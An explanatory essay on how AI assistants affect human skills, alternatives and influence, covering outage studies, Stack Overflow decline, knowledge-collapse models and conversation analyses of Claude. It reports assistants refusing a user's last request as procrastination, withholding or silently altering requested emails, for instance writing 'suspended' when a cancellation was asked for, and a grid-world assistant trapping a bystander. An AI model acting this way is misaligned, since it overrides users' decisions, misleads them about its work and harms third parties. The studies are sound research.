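Accidental outages showed how customer service agents worked without the AI. In one, an engineer's test crashed the system, and nearly every chat went without suggestions. When an outage came a month after agents first got the AI, they dealt with customers hardly any faster than before they had it. When one came after three months, they were clearly faster. Across all outages, chats were roughly 15% to 25% shorter than before the AI arrived.

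The speed-up appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month, but not among those who mostly ignored them. The economists think the first group learned by trying the AI's wording and seeing how customers reacted.

Outages are rare and do not happen at random, so customers may have had easier problems on those days. For single chats, the economists knew how long each one lasted but not whether the agent solved the problem, so a short chat could mean that the agent gave up. The estimates are also noisy. The pattern reduces some of these doubts, because easier customers or ordinary experience on the job would also have shortened the chats of agents who ignored the AI. But the agents who followed it were not a random group and may have been the ones keenest to improve.

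### Why the results differ

An outage lasts from a few minutes to a few hours, so the support agents had no more time to adjust to working without AI than the Polish doctors did. The timing of the test might explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ, but it cannot explain why the agents improved.

Experience probably explains some of the difference. A new agent can learn from replies modelled on the best agents' work because they are better than what she would have written. An endoscopist who has done thousands of examinations has less to learn from the AI and more skill to lose. But the programmers were also beginners with Trio, and they learned less with AI, so being a novice doesn't guarantee that AI will help someone learn.

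The effect on skill also depends on what the AI supplies. The support AI gave agents an example they could use at once, and they could see from the customer's reaction whether it worked. A box on a screen shows a doctor where a polyp is, but not how she should have searched for it. The programmers could get either finished code or explanations, and their scores differed depending on which they got, much as students' scores differed between the two mathematics tutors in Turkey.

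The agents also still wrote most of their replies themselves. Even when the AI was working, it had nothing to suggest in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed only about 38% of the suggestions they got. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Polish doctors also still worked without AI some of the time.

The effect of length of use is the hardest to judge. The agents' benefit grew over months, the Polish study covered three months, and the programmers used the AI for at most 35 minutes. We can infer little from these results about the woman whose assistant has handled her letters and money for ten years.

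Even if using AI causes people to lose skills, the loss may not matter. A programmer who never learns Trio has lost little if AI will always write the code. Goedecke points out that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, not to learn about it, and suggests that engineers may need to set aside time for study, as doctors do. Remembering the exact spelling of commands is probably the least useful thing to study. Debugging is more useful, because someone has to do it when the AI is unavailable or gets the code wrong.

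### Losing the skill of deciding

Brian Patrick Green, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, describes moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea as a hypothesis in 2015, with examples that included automated weapons and social robots. She also thought technology could improve people's moral skills, but she did not expect markets or culture to push it that way.

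Suppose a manager lets an AI decide which of her staff get leave at Christmas. She no longer has to hear from the man whose mother is ill, or explain herself to the woman who has worked the last three Christmases. After a few years she may be worse at weighing such claims, and perhaps at noticing them. This is plausible because many other skills need practice. But it is much harder to test than whether doctors get worse at finding polyps, because researchers disagree about who should get the leave.

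The loss also wouldn't change any measure of power discussed so far. If the manager can still give leave to anyone she likes, with or without the AI, her total and independent power are unchanged. She has become worse at choosing among outcomes, but the measures only count the outcomes she can bring about. Adding independent power to the objective therefore gives an AI a reason to protect her skill at carrying out decisions but not her skill at making them.

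### Deskilling as a problem of environments

Ferdman separates skills from capacities. People have always let skills such as basket-weaving lapse when something better came along, and she thinks losing coding skills may be harmless too. Capacities are more basic, and include thinking and judging, caring for others, creating, and the will to persist at something difficult. In her view, a good life consists partly in exercising these well, so their decline is always a cause for worry.

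People develop capacities slowly, by practising, failing and learning from others who already value what they are teaching. Ferdman therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat deskilling as a failure of personal discipline. She calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it offers few occasions to use a capacity and discourages people from looking for more. She is concerned about many tools that together take over writing, planning, navigating and deciding. A washing machine does not make an environment capacity-hostile, since it saves drudgery and leaves its owner free to do something else.

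The junior developers who stopped taking their questions to senior colleagues, for example, each save time by asking the AI. But a developer who would rather learn from a colleague will find this harder once nobody else asks and the seniors are no longer used to explaining.

Ferdman's main example is the AI personal assistant that organises its user's life. Someone who asks it for a timetable now and then can use the time she saves to exercise her judgement elsewhere. But if it proposes her goals, fills her free hours and reminds her to take breaks, she may start following its plans instead of forming her own. Heitzig and Potham's measure would not register this change, because she can score highly even if years have passed since she last thought about what she wants.

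Parts of Ferdman's argument are open to doubt. A liberal may not want governments or AI developers to decide which capacities make a life good. Her evidence that AI is already eroding these capacities includes the Polish study, which the later Norwegian trial did not confirm. Her claim about personal assistants applies only to people who become too dependent on them, and counting those people would require testing what they do when the assistant is off.

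Ferdman argues that an opportunity is not enough and that the environment has to encourage people to take it. This structural point does not depend on her list of capacities, and it is a reason to doubt the compromise in which an AI offers lessons and lets people refuse them. An offer is surely enough for a nurse's tax return, but when an AI helps her plan her own life, it might do better to ask what she wants to do with a free afternoon before it suggests anything.

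### Which designs lead to deskilling

Using AI does not necessarily cause deskilling, because the support agents who used it seem to have become better at their work even without it. Nor does the evidence show that AI use usually causes deskilling. The best evidence that experts lose a skill is one observational study, and the best evidence that novices fail to acquire one is a small trial with a single short task. The results support a narrower conclusion, that deskilling is likely when the AI produces finished work and the user no longer has to figure anything out.

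An AI that maximises total power has a reason to choose a design that does the whole task for the user. In the programming trial, people who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39% on the quiz, while those who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The objective rewards finishing two and a half minutes sooner, through its discount factor. It gives no weight to the 26-point difference in quiz scores, except where the programmer's understanding helps her direct the AI or catch its errors.

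## How alternatives to the assistant disappear

A person can keep all her skills and still lose independent power, because what she can do without the AI also depends on who else would help her. Suppose a shopkeeper has never known how to file his taxes and has always taken them to a local accountant. He then gets an AI assistant, which does them better. Five years later, the accountant has retired, nobody has taken over the practice because most of its clients have assistants too, and the shopkeeper's papers are in a format that only his assistant can read. He knows as much about tax as before, but if the assistant stops working, he has nowhere to take his return.

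### Three causes that look alike

An alternative can disappear because the assistant is better, because the assistant's objective rewards removing rivals, or because its provider profits when customers can't leave. The shopkeeper sees the same thing in each case: the accountant goes out of business, and the shopkeeper stays with the assistant.

If the assistant is better than a human accountant, the accountant's practice can close without anyone planning it. His clients leave one at a time, each for a good reason, until the remaining clients' fees no longer cover his rent. Each departure makes it a little more likely that the others will lose their accountant, but the client who leaves has no reason to consider that.

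An AI's objective matters if the AI can influence what happens to its rivals. An AI that maximises uplift gains directly when a rival closes, and one that maximises total power has no reason to prevent the closure.

Lock-in depends on switching costs, which are the time, money and effort a customer needs to change providers. Suppose the shopkeeper would need thirty hours to re-enter his suppliers, repeat his standing instructions and correct a new assistant's early mistakes. A rival has to save him more than thirty hours to make switching worthwhile, so his present provider can be somewhat worse and still keep him. The provider can also make leaving harder without making the assistant less obedient, for example by storing his records in its own format. Fewer rivals will enter a market where they have to be that much better to win a customer.

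One way to tell lock-in from quality is to make switching easy. If the shopkeeper stayed even when the provider had to hand over his records in a form any rival could use, the assistant would probably be better for him, or he would be used to it. If he left, he had been staying because of the records. Testing whether the objective matters requires running the same AI with a different objective and seeing whether it still drives out the rival.

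In practice the causes combine, since a better assistant attracts the customers whose records later lock them in, but they need different remedies. Portable records help when a provider makes leaving hard, but they don't stop an AI from gaining when its rivals close. That requires changing the AI's objective, which wouldn't make leaving the provider any easier. If customers left the accountant only because the assistant was better, there may be nothing to correct.

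### Three unreliable helpers and one reliable assistant

Suppose the shopkeeper has three helpers who can each do his paperwork. Each is available 90% of the time, independently of the others. All three are unavailable at once 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the time, which is about nine hours a year. If he replaces them with an assistant that is available 99% of the time, he is without help 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, even though the assistant is more reliable than any one of the helpers.

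The switch may still be worthwhile, because the assistant does more when it works. Suppose he has 5 bits of power with a helper, 6 with the assistant and 3 with neither. His average is then just under 5 bits with the three helpers and 5.97 with the assistant. Even under Heitzig and Potham's exponential reward, which gives heavy weight to the hours when he has little power, the assistant's expected penalty is about half that of the helpers. An AI that maximised either his average power or this reward would therefore recommend the switch, which would be good advice for most paperwork.

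He could do better still by using the assistant and keeping one of his old helpers. He would then be without help 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, the same as before. But a helper who works only when the assistant is down would do 0.9% of the work, compared with about a third when three helpers shared it. The helper will go out of business unless somebody pays them to be on standby.

If all three helpers rely on the same internet connection and it fails 1% of the time, having three of them is only slightly better for him than having the assistant.

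### Questions programmers no longer ask in public

Stack Overflow is a website where volunteers answer one another's programming questions and anyone can read the answers later. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was an obvious place for a programmer to look for help.

Activity on Stack Overflow then fell quickly. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to these forums. The comparison rules out causes that reduced posting on all the forums alike. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a later estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that questions fell by about a quarter within six months.

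The people who gave help also became less active. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, and 26% fewer questions with an answer the asker accepted. This is a before-and-after count, so some of the fall may reflect a decline that was already under way.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed about 2.3 million questions on thirty programming languages until November 2025. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80% lower than if the earlier trend had continued. The estimate uses no comparison forum, and extending a two-year trend for another three years is uncertain, but the fall is so large that the estimate could be well off and still show a large decline.

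Han and colleagues also had an AI sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty, after checking its judgements against those of human annotators. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. New questions tended to fall most for languages that already had the most questions on the site, which AI models had probably learned best. The researchers conclude that easy and well-documented knowledge erodes first.

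These percentages are shares of a shrinking total. If Python questions also fell by 80%, programmers now ask about twenty of every hundred questions they would have asked. About eleven of those are advanced, compared with fifteen before, and only one is basic, compared with thirty-three. So programmers probably ask fewer questions of every kind, but the number of advanced questions has fallen much less.

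A programmer whose assistant is down can still look up how to sort a list on a question-and-answer site, because somebody asked about it years ago. But a beginner using a library that came out last year may find nothing, because other beginners asked their assistants in private. The site may also have trouble replacing its experts if people no longer start by answering the easy questions.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that the discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count it. A programmer who asks a colleague still has an alternative to her assistant, even if outsiders no longer benefit from the answer. A study by Burtch and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Code* (2025), gives some support to a limited reading of the decline. It found fewer questions on Stack Overflow but no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. However, some questions do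 seem to have gone to the AI, such as the syntax questions that junior developers no longer ask their senior colleagues.

### A model of knowledge collapse

A programmer who asks an AI in private gets her answer, but the next person with the same problem finds nothing to read. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, turned this effect into a mathematical model. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, and assume that the second is worthless without the first. The argument then runs as follows:

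1. People put effort into learning about their own case. As a by-product, they add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares.
2. Each person's addition is tiny, so nobody makes an effort for the sake of the shared stock.
3. An AI gives people accurate advice about their own case. Effort now gains them less, so they make less of it.
4. The shared stock receives fewer additions while old knowledge goes out of date.
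5. With less general knowledge, effort is less rewarding for the next generation, which makes less effort again.

In symbols, *X* is the precision of general knowledge and *e* is each person's effort:

$$X_{t+1}=\left[\Sigma^2+\frac{1}{X_t+\lambda I e_t}\right]^{-1}$$

Here *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *λ* is how much a unit of effort adds, and *Σ²* is how fast the world changes. If nobody made any effort, *X* would shrink towards zero. Effort rises with *X* and falls as the AI becomes more accurate.

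Whether knowledge can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the critical value is 4. When the stock of knowledge is already small, halving it divides the effort needed to maintain it by four and the reward for effort by the square root of two. If the elasticity is 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough to maintain the smaller stock, so it recovers. If the elasticity is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, and the stock keeps shrinking.

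Below the critical value, the model settles at a single positive level of knowledge, which is lower when the AI is more accurate. Above the critical value, there can be a tipping point, and a society that starts below it loses all its knowledge instead of keeping most of it. A more accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge disappears whatever the starting level. People then have excellent advice about their own case but lack the understanding they need to use it.

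More accurate AI can therefore make people worse off in the long run, even though it helps each of them at the time. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, suggests a moratorium on AI that gives such personal advice, lasting until the stock of knowledge has recovered, and then a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Better pooling of human knowledge, by contrast, always helps in the model.

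As Kallel and El Louadi stress, nobody has estimated the elasticity all this depends on. A value of 4 is high, since it means that halving the reward for effort would make people cut their effort by 94%. Doctors have to train for years whether or not an AI could advise them, and Acemoglu and colleagues agree that such requirements make collapse less likely. Stack Overflow volunteers have no such obligation, and the 80% fall in their posting suggests a strong response. It doesn't give the elasticity, though, because nobody knows how much ChatGPT reduced the reward for posting.

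Other assumptions also make the model's predictions pessimistic. In the basic version, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that AI has helped scientists design proteins. When they let AI generate some general knowledge without people, the pattern is the same, except that the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero. People might also spend the effort they save on harder problems, which would add to the stock. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model lives and learns separately, so no older people are around to maintain knowledge.

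The model is useful even if collapse is unlikely, because it shows how one person's reliance on AI can reduce another's independent power. An AI that protected only its own user's independent power would miss this effect, since her contribution to the shared stock is too small to affect what she can do herself. A million such assistants could each meet that standard and still, together, empty the forum that all their users would need in an outage.

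In a related theoretical paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study systems that pool many people's knowledge and return it to them. They find that when a single global system replaces specialised local ones, people learn less well about at least one subject. This suggests that a general assistant could be better than the forums it replaces on most subjects and still be worse on a subject that one of them covered.

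### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can also disempower another person while trying to help its user. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) demonstrates this in small simulated grids with two people, the user and a bystander. In the main example, each earns a reward by touching a key and then reaching a star. Both can stand on the star at once, so one can succeed without the other failing.

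Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise a user's empowerment, which it estimated by simulating random moves. The user started in a corner, trapped by boxes that only the assistant could move. The assistant learned to push a box to the right, which let the user out but shut a bystander in a hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved aside without pushing the box. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but the bystander's loss did not affect its score.

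Three other objectives that ignore people's goals had the same result, including the variance proxy that Du and colleagues used for their lunar lander. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do this more and more often, probably because the two people cannot pass through each other, so the user's moves have more predictable results when the bystander stands still.

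Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the key and the star, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of 110 layouts. These layouts provide limited independent evidence because they all had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and the assistant could not see anyone's goals. The result shows that the harm doesn't require conflicting goals, but it is weak evidence of how often the harm would happen elsewhere. Yang and colleagues designed the grids by hand and note that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can use at a time.

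Their remedy was to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

Homes have many bottlenecks, such as a narrow kitchen or a shared family car. Suppose the user is an elderly woman and the bystander is the daughter who looks after her. An assistant that keeps the daughter out of the way may help the mother get around. But the daughter would also be the one to help if the assistant failed, so keeping her away reduces the mother's independent power as well as the daughter's influence. Heitzig and Potham's objective counts everyone's power, so it would penalise the assistant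 for blocking the daughter. It would not penalise the mother's loss of a backup unless it accounted for the possibility that the assistant fails.

### Institutions that need people less

Sometimes a person loses influence because other people no longer need her. A nurse has influence over her hospital partly because it cannot run without nurses. If AI and robots take over most nursing, she may be as skilled as ever, but the hospital no longer worries about a strike. Her assistant can write her a better complaint, but the hospital has less reason to answer it.

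Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about whole societies:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
3. AI that replaces people reduces this dependence.
4. People then have less leverage, and institutions drift away from what people want.
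5. The drift spreads, since companies with economic power can use it to influence governments and culture.
6. In the end, people could lose nearly all influence over what happens to them.

People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI always does exactly what its user or owner asks. An objective that scores a person's power would reflect this loss only if its model of the world included the reasons institutions have for listening to her.

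Kulveit and colleagues support the second step with history. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens. People who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Pettit's example of an oil-rich ruler, whose subjects live well as long as he feels generous, fits this kind of state.

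The government could respond by taxing the profits from AI and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed them for revenue.

Citizens do gain influence from being needed as workers and soldiers, but this may matter less than the argument implies. Most pensioners neither work nor serve in the army, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these democracies still need most of their citizens, so they don't show what would happen if governments needed hardly anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The last step of the argument depends on that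 assumption because it requires AI to replace people almost everywhere, but a single profession could lose its leverage much sooner.

### When a backup is worth its cost

Many displaced tools are not worth saving, because keeping them in use usually means paying more for a worse result. Few people miss the telephone directory, and a country that had protected every trade would still employ lamplighters. Many of the basic questions missing from Stack Overflow would have repeated old ones, and the accountant had no duty to work past retirement in case a former client's assistant broke down.

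This is a good objection to keeping old tools in everyday use. But a backup can be worth having even if it is worse at everything, just as a fire escape is worth having although nobody would choose it over the stairs. A simple rule is to keep a backup if

$$\text{cost} < P(\text{assistant is out})\times P(\text{backup then works})\times \text{loss avoided}$$

For the shopkeeper, a helper who is available 90% of the time would cover 0.9% of the year, or just over three days. If the helper charges the equivalent of one day's takings a year to remain available, that is cheap for a shopkeeper who has to close whenever he has no help, but not worth paying if the assistant only does his accounts, which can wait until next week.

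The length of an outage matters as much as how often outages happen. An assistant that is unavailable 1% of the time might be down for about a quarter of an hour every day, or for one whole year in a hundred. Nearly anyone can wait a quarter of an hour, but in a year-long outage the shopkeeper needs someone to take over the work, so it matters how quickly he could find or train that person. Training a new bookkeeper might take a few months, but training a surgeon takes many years. The case for keeping surgeons who can operate without AI is therefore much stronger than the case for keeping bookkeepers who can work without it.

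A backup that one customer pays for also protects everyone else who might need it, so each customer would rather let someone else pay. Electricity networks deal with this by paying some power stations to stand ready and charging all their customers for it. A town could do the same with a few human accountants, though it would have to give them enough real work to stay competent.

Portable records are often a cheaper precaution. They let users switch from the assistant to an existing rival within hours, though they don't keep any old tool available.

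## How people rely on present assistants and what developers permit

A shopkeeper who gives up his backup for an AI assistant may be careless, or he may have sensibly decided that his accounts can wait if it fails. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, was an early attempt to say when relying on an AI goes wrong. It lists how deeply people depend on AI assistants as one of the features that distinguish them from earlier software. People can depend on an assistant emotionally, for comfort, or materially, to keep their work or household running. Gabriel and colleagues warn against exploiting emotional dependence, and against letting people become materially dependent without an adequate commitment to their needs.

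On this account, deep dependence is not a fault in itself. A diabetic depends on insulin to survive, and nobody thinks she should practise doing without it. But the more she depends on it, the more she needs a supplier committed to her.

### Disempowerment without a loss of options

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that it might be disempowering people. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Having fewer options is not part of this definition.

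Suppose a woman has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her position, and she might submit it because she is short of time.

This definition depends little on how many bits of control a person has. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is not situationally disempowered, although he controls almost nothing. Someone who has a satellite receiver and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered either, because Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By contrast, the woman with 6 bits would be disempowered if her assistant had persuaded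 her that her honest brother was stealing from her. She could still bring about any of 64 outcomes, but she would be choosing among them based on a falsehood.

Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. The potential exists even if the doctor always acts as the patient would wish.

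### A week of conversations with Claude

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger Claude model rated the severity of each of the three kinds of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability.

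Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

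Some conversations contained evidence that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values.

The reliance ratings come closest to measuring dependence. Severe reliance appeared in fewer than one in 300 conversations but more than one in 10,000. At this level, people said they could not function without the AI. Some asked it whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. About a quarter of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Most of the rest came from people who had some human support and used the AI to fill the gaps.

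A transcript can't show whether the AI replaced other help or the person started using it after that help was gone. A widower who talks to Claude every evening may have gained a good deal if he had no friends nearby, but he has lost an alternative if he stopped seeing his friends because Claude was easier company.

These ratings also miss the kind of dependence that an empowerment objective might produce. A programmer who can no longer write code alone would probably never say so to the AI, and the first filter would probably discard her conversations as technical work. The woman whose assistant has run her finances for ten years has no reason to sound distressed while the assistant still works. The ratings detect only people who talk about their dependence. Finding the others would require testing them after they lose access.

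### Complete scripts for personal messages

The potential for distorted action mostly took the form of complete scripting, in which Claude wrote finished text for a personal decision and the user appeared to use it unchanged. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis, along with instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users sent the message, came back with the answer and asked for the next message, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges.

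A shy man who uses an assistant to write messages would gain total power, because he can now send many kinds of message that he couldn't have written himself, and he can still reject any of them. His independent power may not have changed, since he can still write his own clumsy messages. The assistant's messages may have no connection to what he feels, and neither measure accounts for that.

In about fifty cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, and they often regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". This is the study's best evidence that scripting can go wrong, but regret is an imperfect sign because many of these messages had led to a rejection or a quarrel. A man whose scripted message won him a second date has no reason to complain, even though the words were no more his own.

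The opposite error is also possible. Someone who hates writing condolence letters may want a decent one and be glad to sign it. Her conversation could look the same as conversations that other users regretted, and only she could explain the difference.

### What transcripts can and cannot show

People may act on advice and never return to report what happened, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound. They found no cases of actually distorted value judgements in that week, but people whose values have shifted may not notice the change.

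The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A rater who marked everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe. The model also flagged some conversations for the user's submission to the AI when the user had in fact made the AI act as a servant. The data come from one company's assistant, and another company's users may differ.

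Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise was too gradual for the new models to explain all of it. Conversations on personal subjects also became more common, but the rate of moderate or severe potential rose within those subjects as well. Perhaps people had grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may have bothered to rate ordinary work, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

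### Changing one's mind

Someone who uses an assistant for months gives it a detailed picture of herself, which makes it more useful until she changes her mind. Wei Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant's accumulated understanding of a user overrides her current instruction without her permission. In one public report that Yang collected, a user asked for one last image prompt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the request procrastination and refused.

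To test this in a controlled experiment, Yang had six models each hold ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed an employee named Alex. The executive then reversed course, for instance by asking for an email that offered Alex the job back. The models produced a usable email or announcement in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of its 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. When five of the models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they fulfilled all 130. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies or softer wording.

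In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep her company private and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 replies. In 45 it withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one saying the public listing was paused or delayed.

Some of this resistance may be reasonable. The simulated executive gave no reason for the reversal, and a good colleague might well ask for one before writing the email. But that colleague would be open about his doubts instead of writing a different email. Yang did not test what the models do when users give a reason.

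Yang then studied the effect on people, using scripted replies instead of a live model. The 360 participants, all U.S. residents, imagined managing a $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an AI on a letter urging others to invest. After the lead investor pulled out most of his money, the participants all chose to withdraw completely and asked the AI for a cancellation letter. The AI's response varied at random.

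| What the AI did | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation | Wanted to cancel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 88% | 57% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the user's own main reason | 47% | 47% | 35% |
| Reopened the decision without citing it | 55% | 55% | 43% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 61% | 61% | 43% |
| Openly opposed cancelling, citing their earlier work | 60% | 60% | 40% |
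| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 87% | 12% | 30% |

Open resistance stopped many people from acting, but everyone who did act sent the letter they had asked for. The switched letter hardly reduced the number who acted, but most of those who acted carried out a decision they had not asked for. Participants who got the switched letter rated the AI as no more inclined to question their decision than did participants whose AI complied. They could have checked the letter, since all of it was in front of them, and being able to check is one of the tests for delegated control. Evidently a chance to check doesn't help much when people have no reason to suspect anything. They might have read more carefully with real money at stake, and the experiment did not let them edit the letter themselves.

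These results are more about whether assistants obey people than whether people depend on them, since anyone in the experiment could have written a cancellation letter alone. They suggest that a measure of total power can be too high if it assumes that the assistant will do what it is told. If an assistant writes "suspended" whichever of two letters a person requests, it gives her zero bits of control over which letter she gets. An empowerment objective would penalize the assistant for this, so it does not reward the harm of lock-in.

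### Approval as a training signal

None of this evidence comes from assistants trained to maximise human power. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers usually train a model on a large body of text and then adjust it using people's judgements of its replies, often together with material based on written rules. Developers commonly use these judgements to train a preference model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. The method Sharma and colleagues describe includes no measure of human power, and they call for preference models that would include empowerment. The code assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained for empowerment was a research system that eighteen people tried.

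The two studies therefore show over-reliance and lost control arising under other kinds of training. They don't test the argument that an AI would make itself indispensable if its score counted what people can do through it. Testing that would require comparing two assistants with the same abilities but different objectives, and testing their users with the assistants switched off.

They do show that the usual training signal has a related weakness. Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Even users who had clearly adopted false beliefs gave more approval than average. Approval was below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that people had acted or judged against their own values.

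Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude generate 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of selected replies that were disempowering. Selecting with this model therefore didn't steer Claude away from disempowering people, though selecting for raw approval might have pushed Claude towards it more strongly. The conversations were artificial, and the model that judged the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

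An assistant trained on approval is rewarded according to how a person feels about a conversation when it ends. Like total power, approval doesn't measure what she could do next year without the assistant.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, says that Claude should avoid fostering excessive engagement or reliance on itself if this isn't in a person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it. Claude should act differently if the person has said that she wants to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional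 support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other support in her life.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" in October 2025. The section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant, with examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, and that it tests its models for replies that might reinforce such reliance.

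The Model Spec also has rules, added by OpenAI in September 2025, for assistants that act on a person's behalf. Such an assistant should do only what the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, prefer reversible steps, and tell the user about irreversible ones. These rules concern control more than reliance, but they would count against an assistant that turned a cancellation into a suspension without telling the user.

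OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to its announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the new version has five main values, including human agency and care, and new guidance on memory and personalisation, the areas where Yang found that assistants can hold people to an earlier self. The announcement doesn't explain what human agency requires when somebody relies on the model for ordinary work.

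The two companies' rules overlap most on loneliness. Under either set of rules, an assistant would treat the widower who talks to it every evening in much the same way, keeping him company and taking an interest in his friends. But the section on real-world ties gives little guidance on a sociable woman who can no longer manage her own money. Anthropic's test applies to her because it covers any kind of reliance, but Claude has to work out what she would endorse.

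Neither set of rules is proof of how assistants behave. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Sharma and colleagues studied a week that came a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they could not test whether its rule about reliance works.

### Would she endorse it on reflection?

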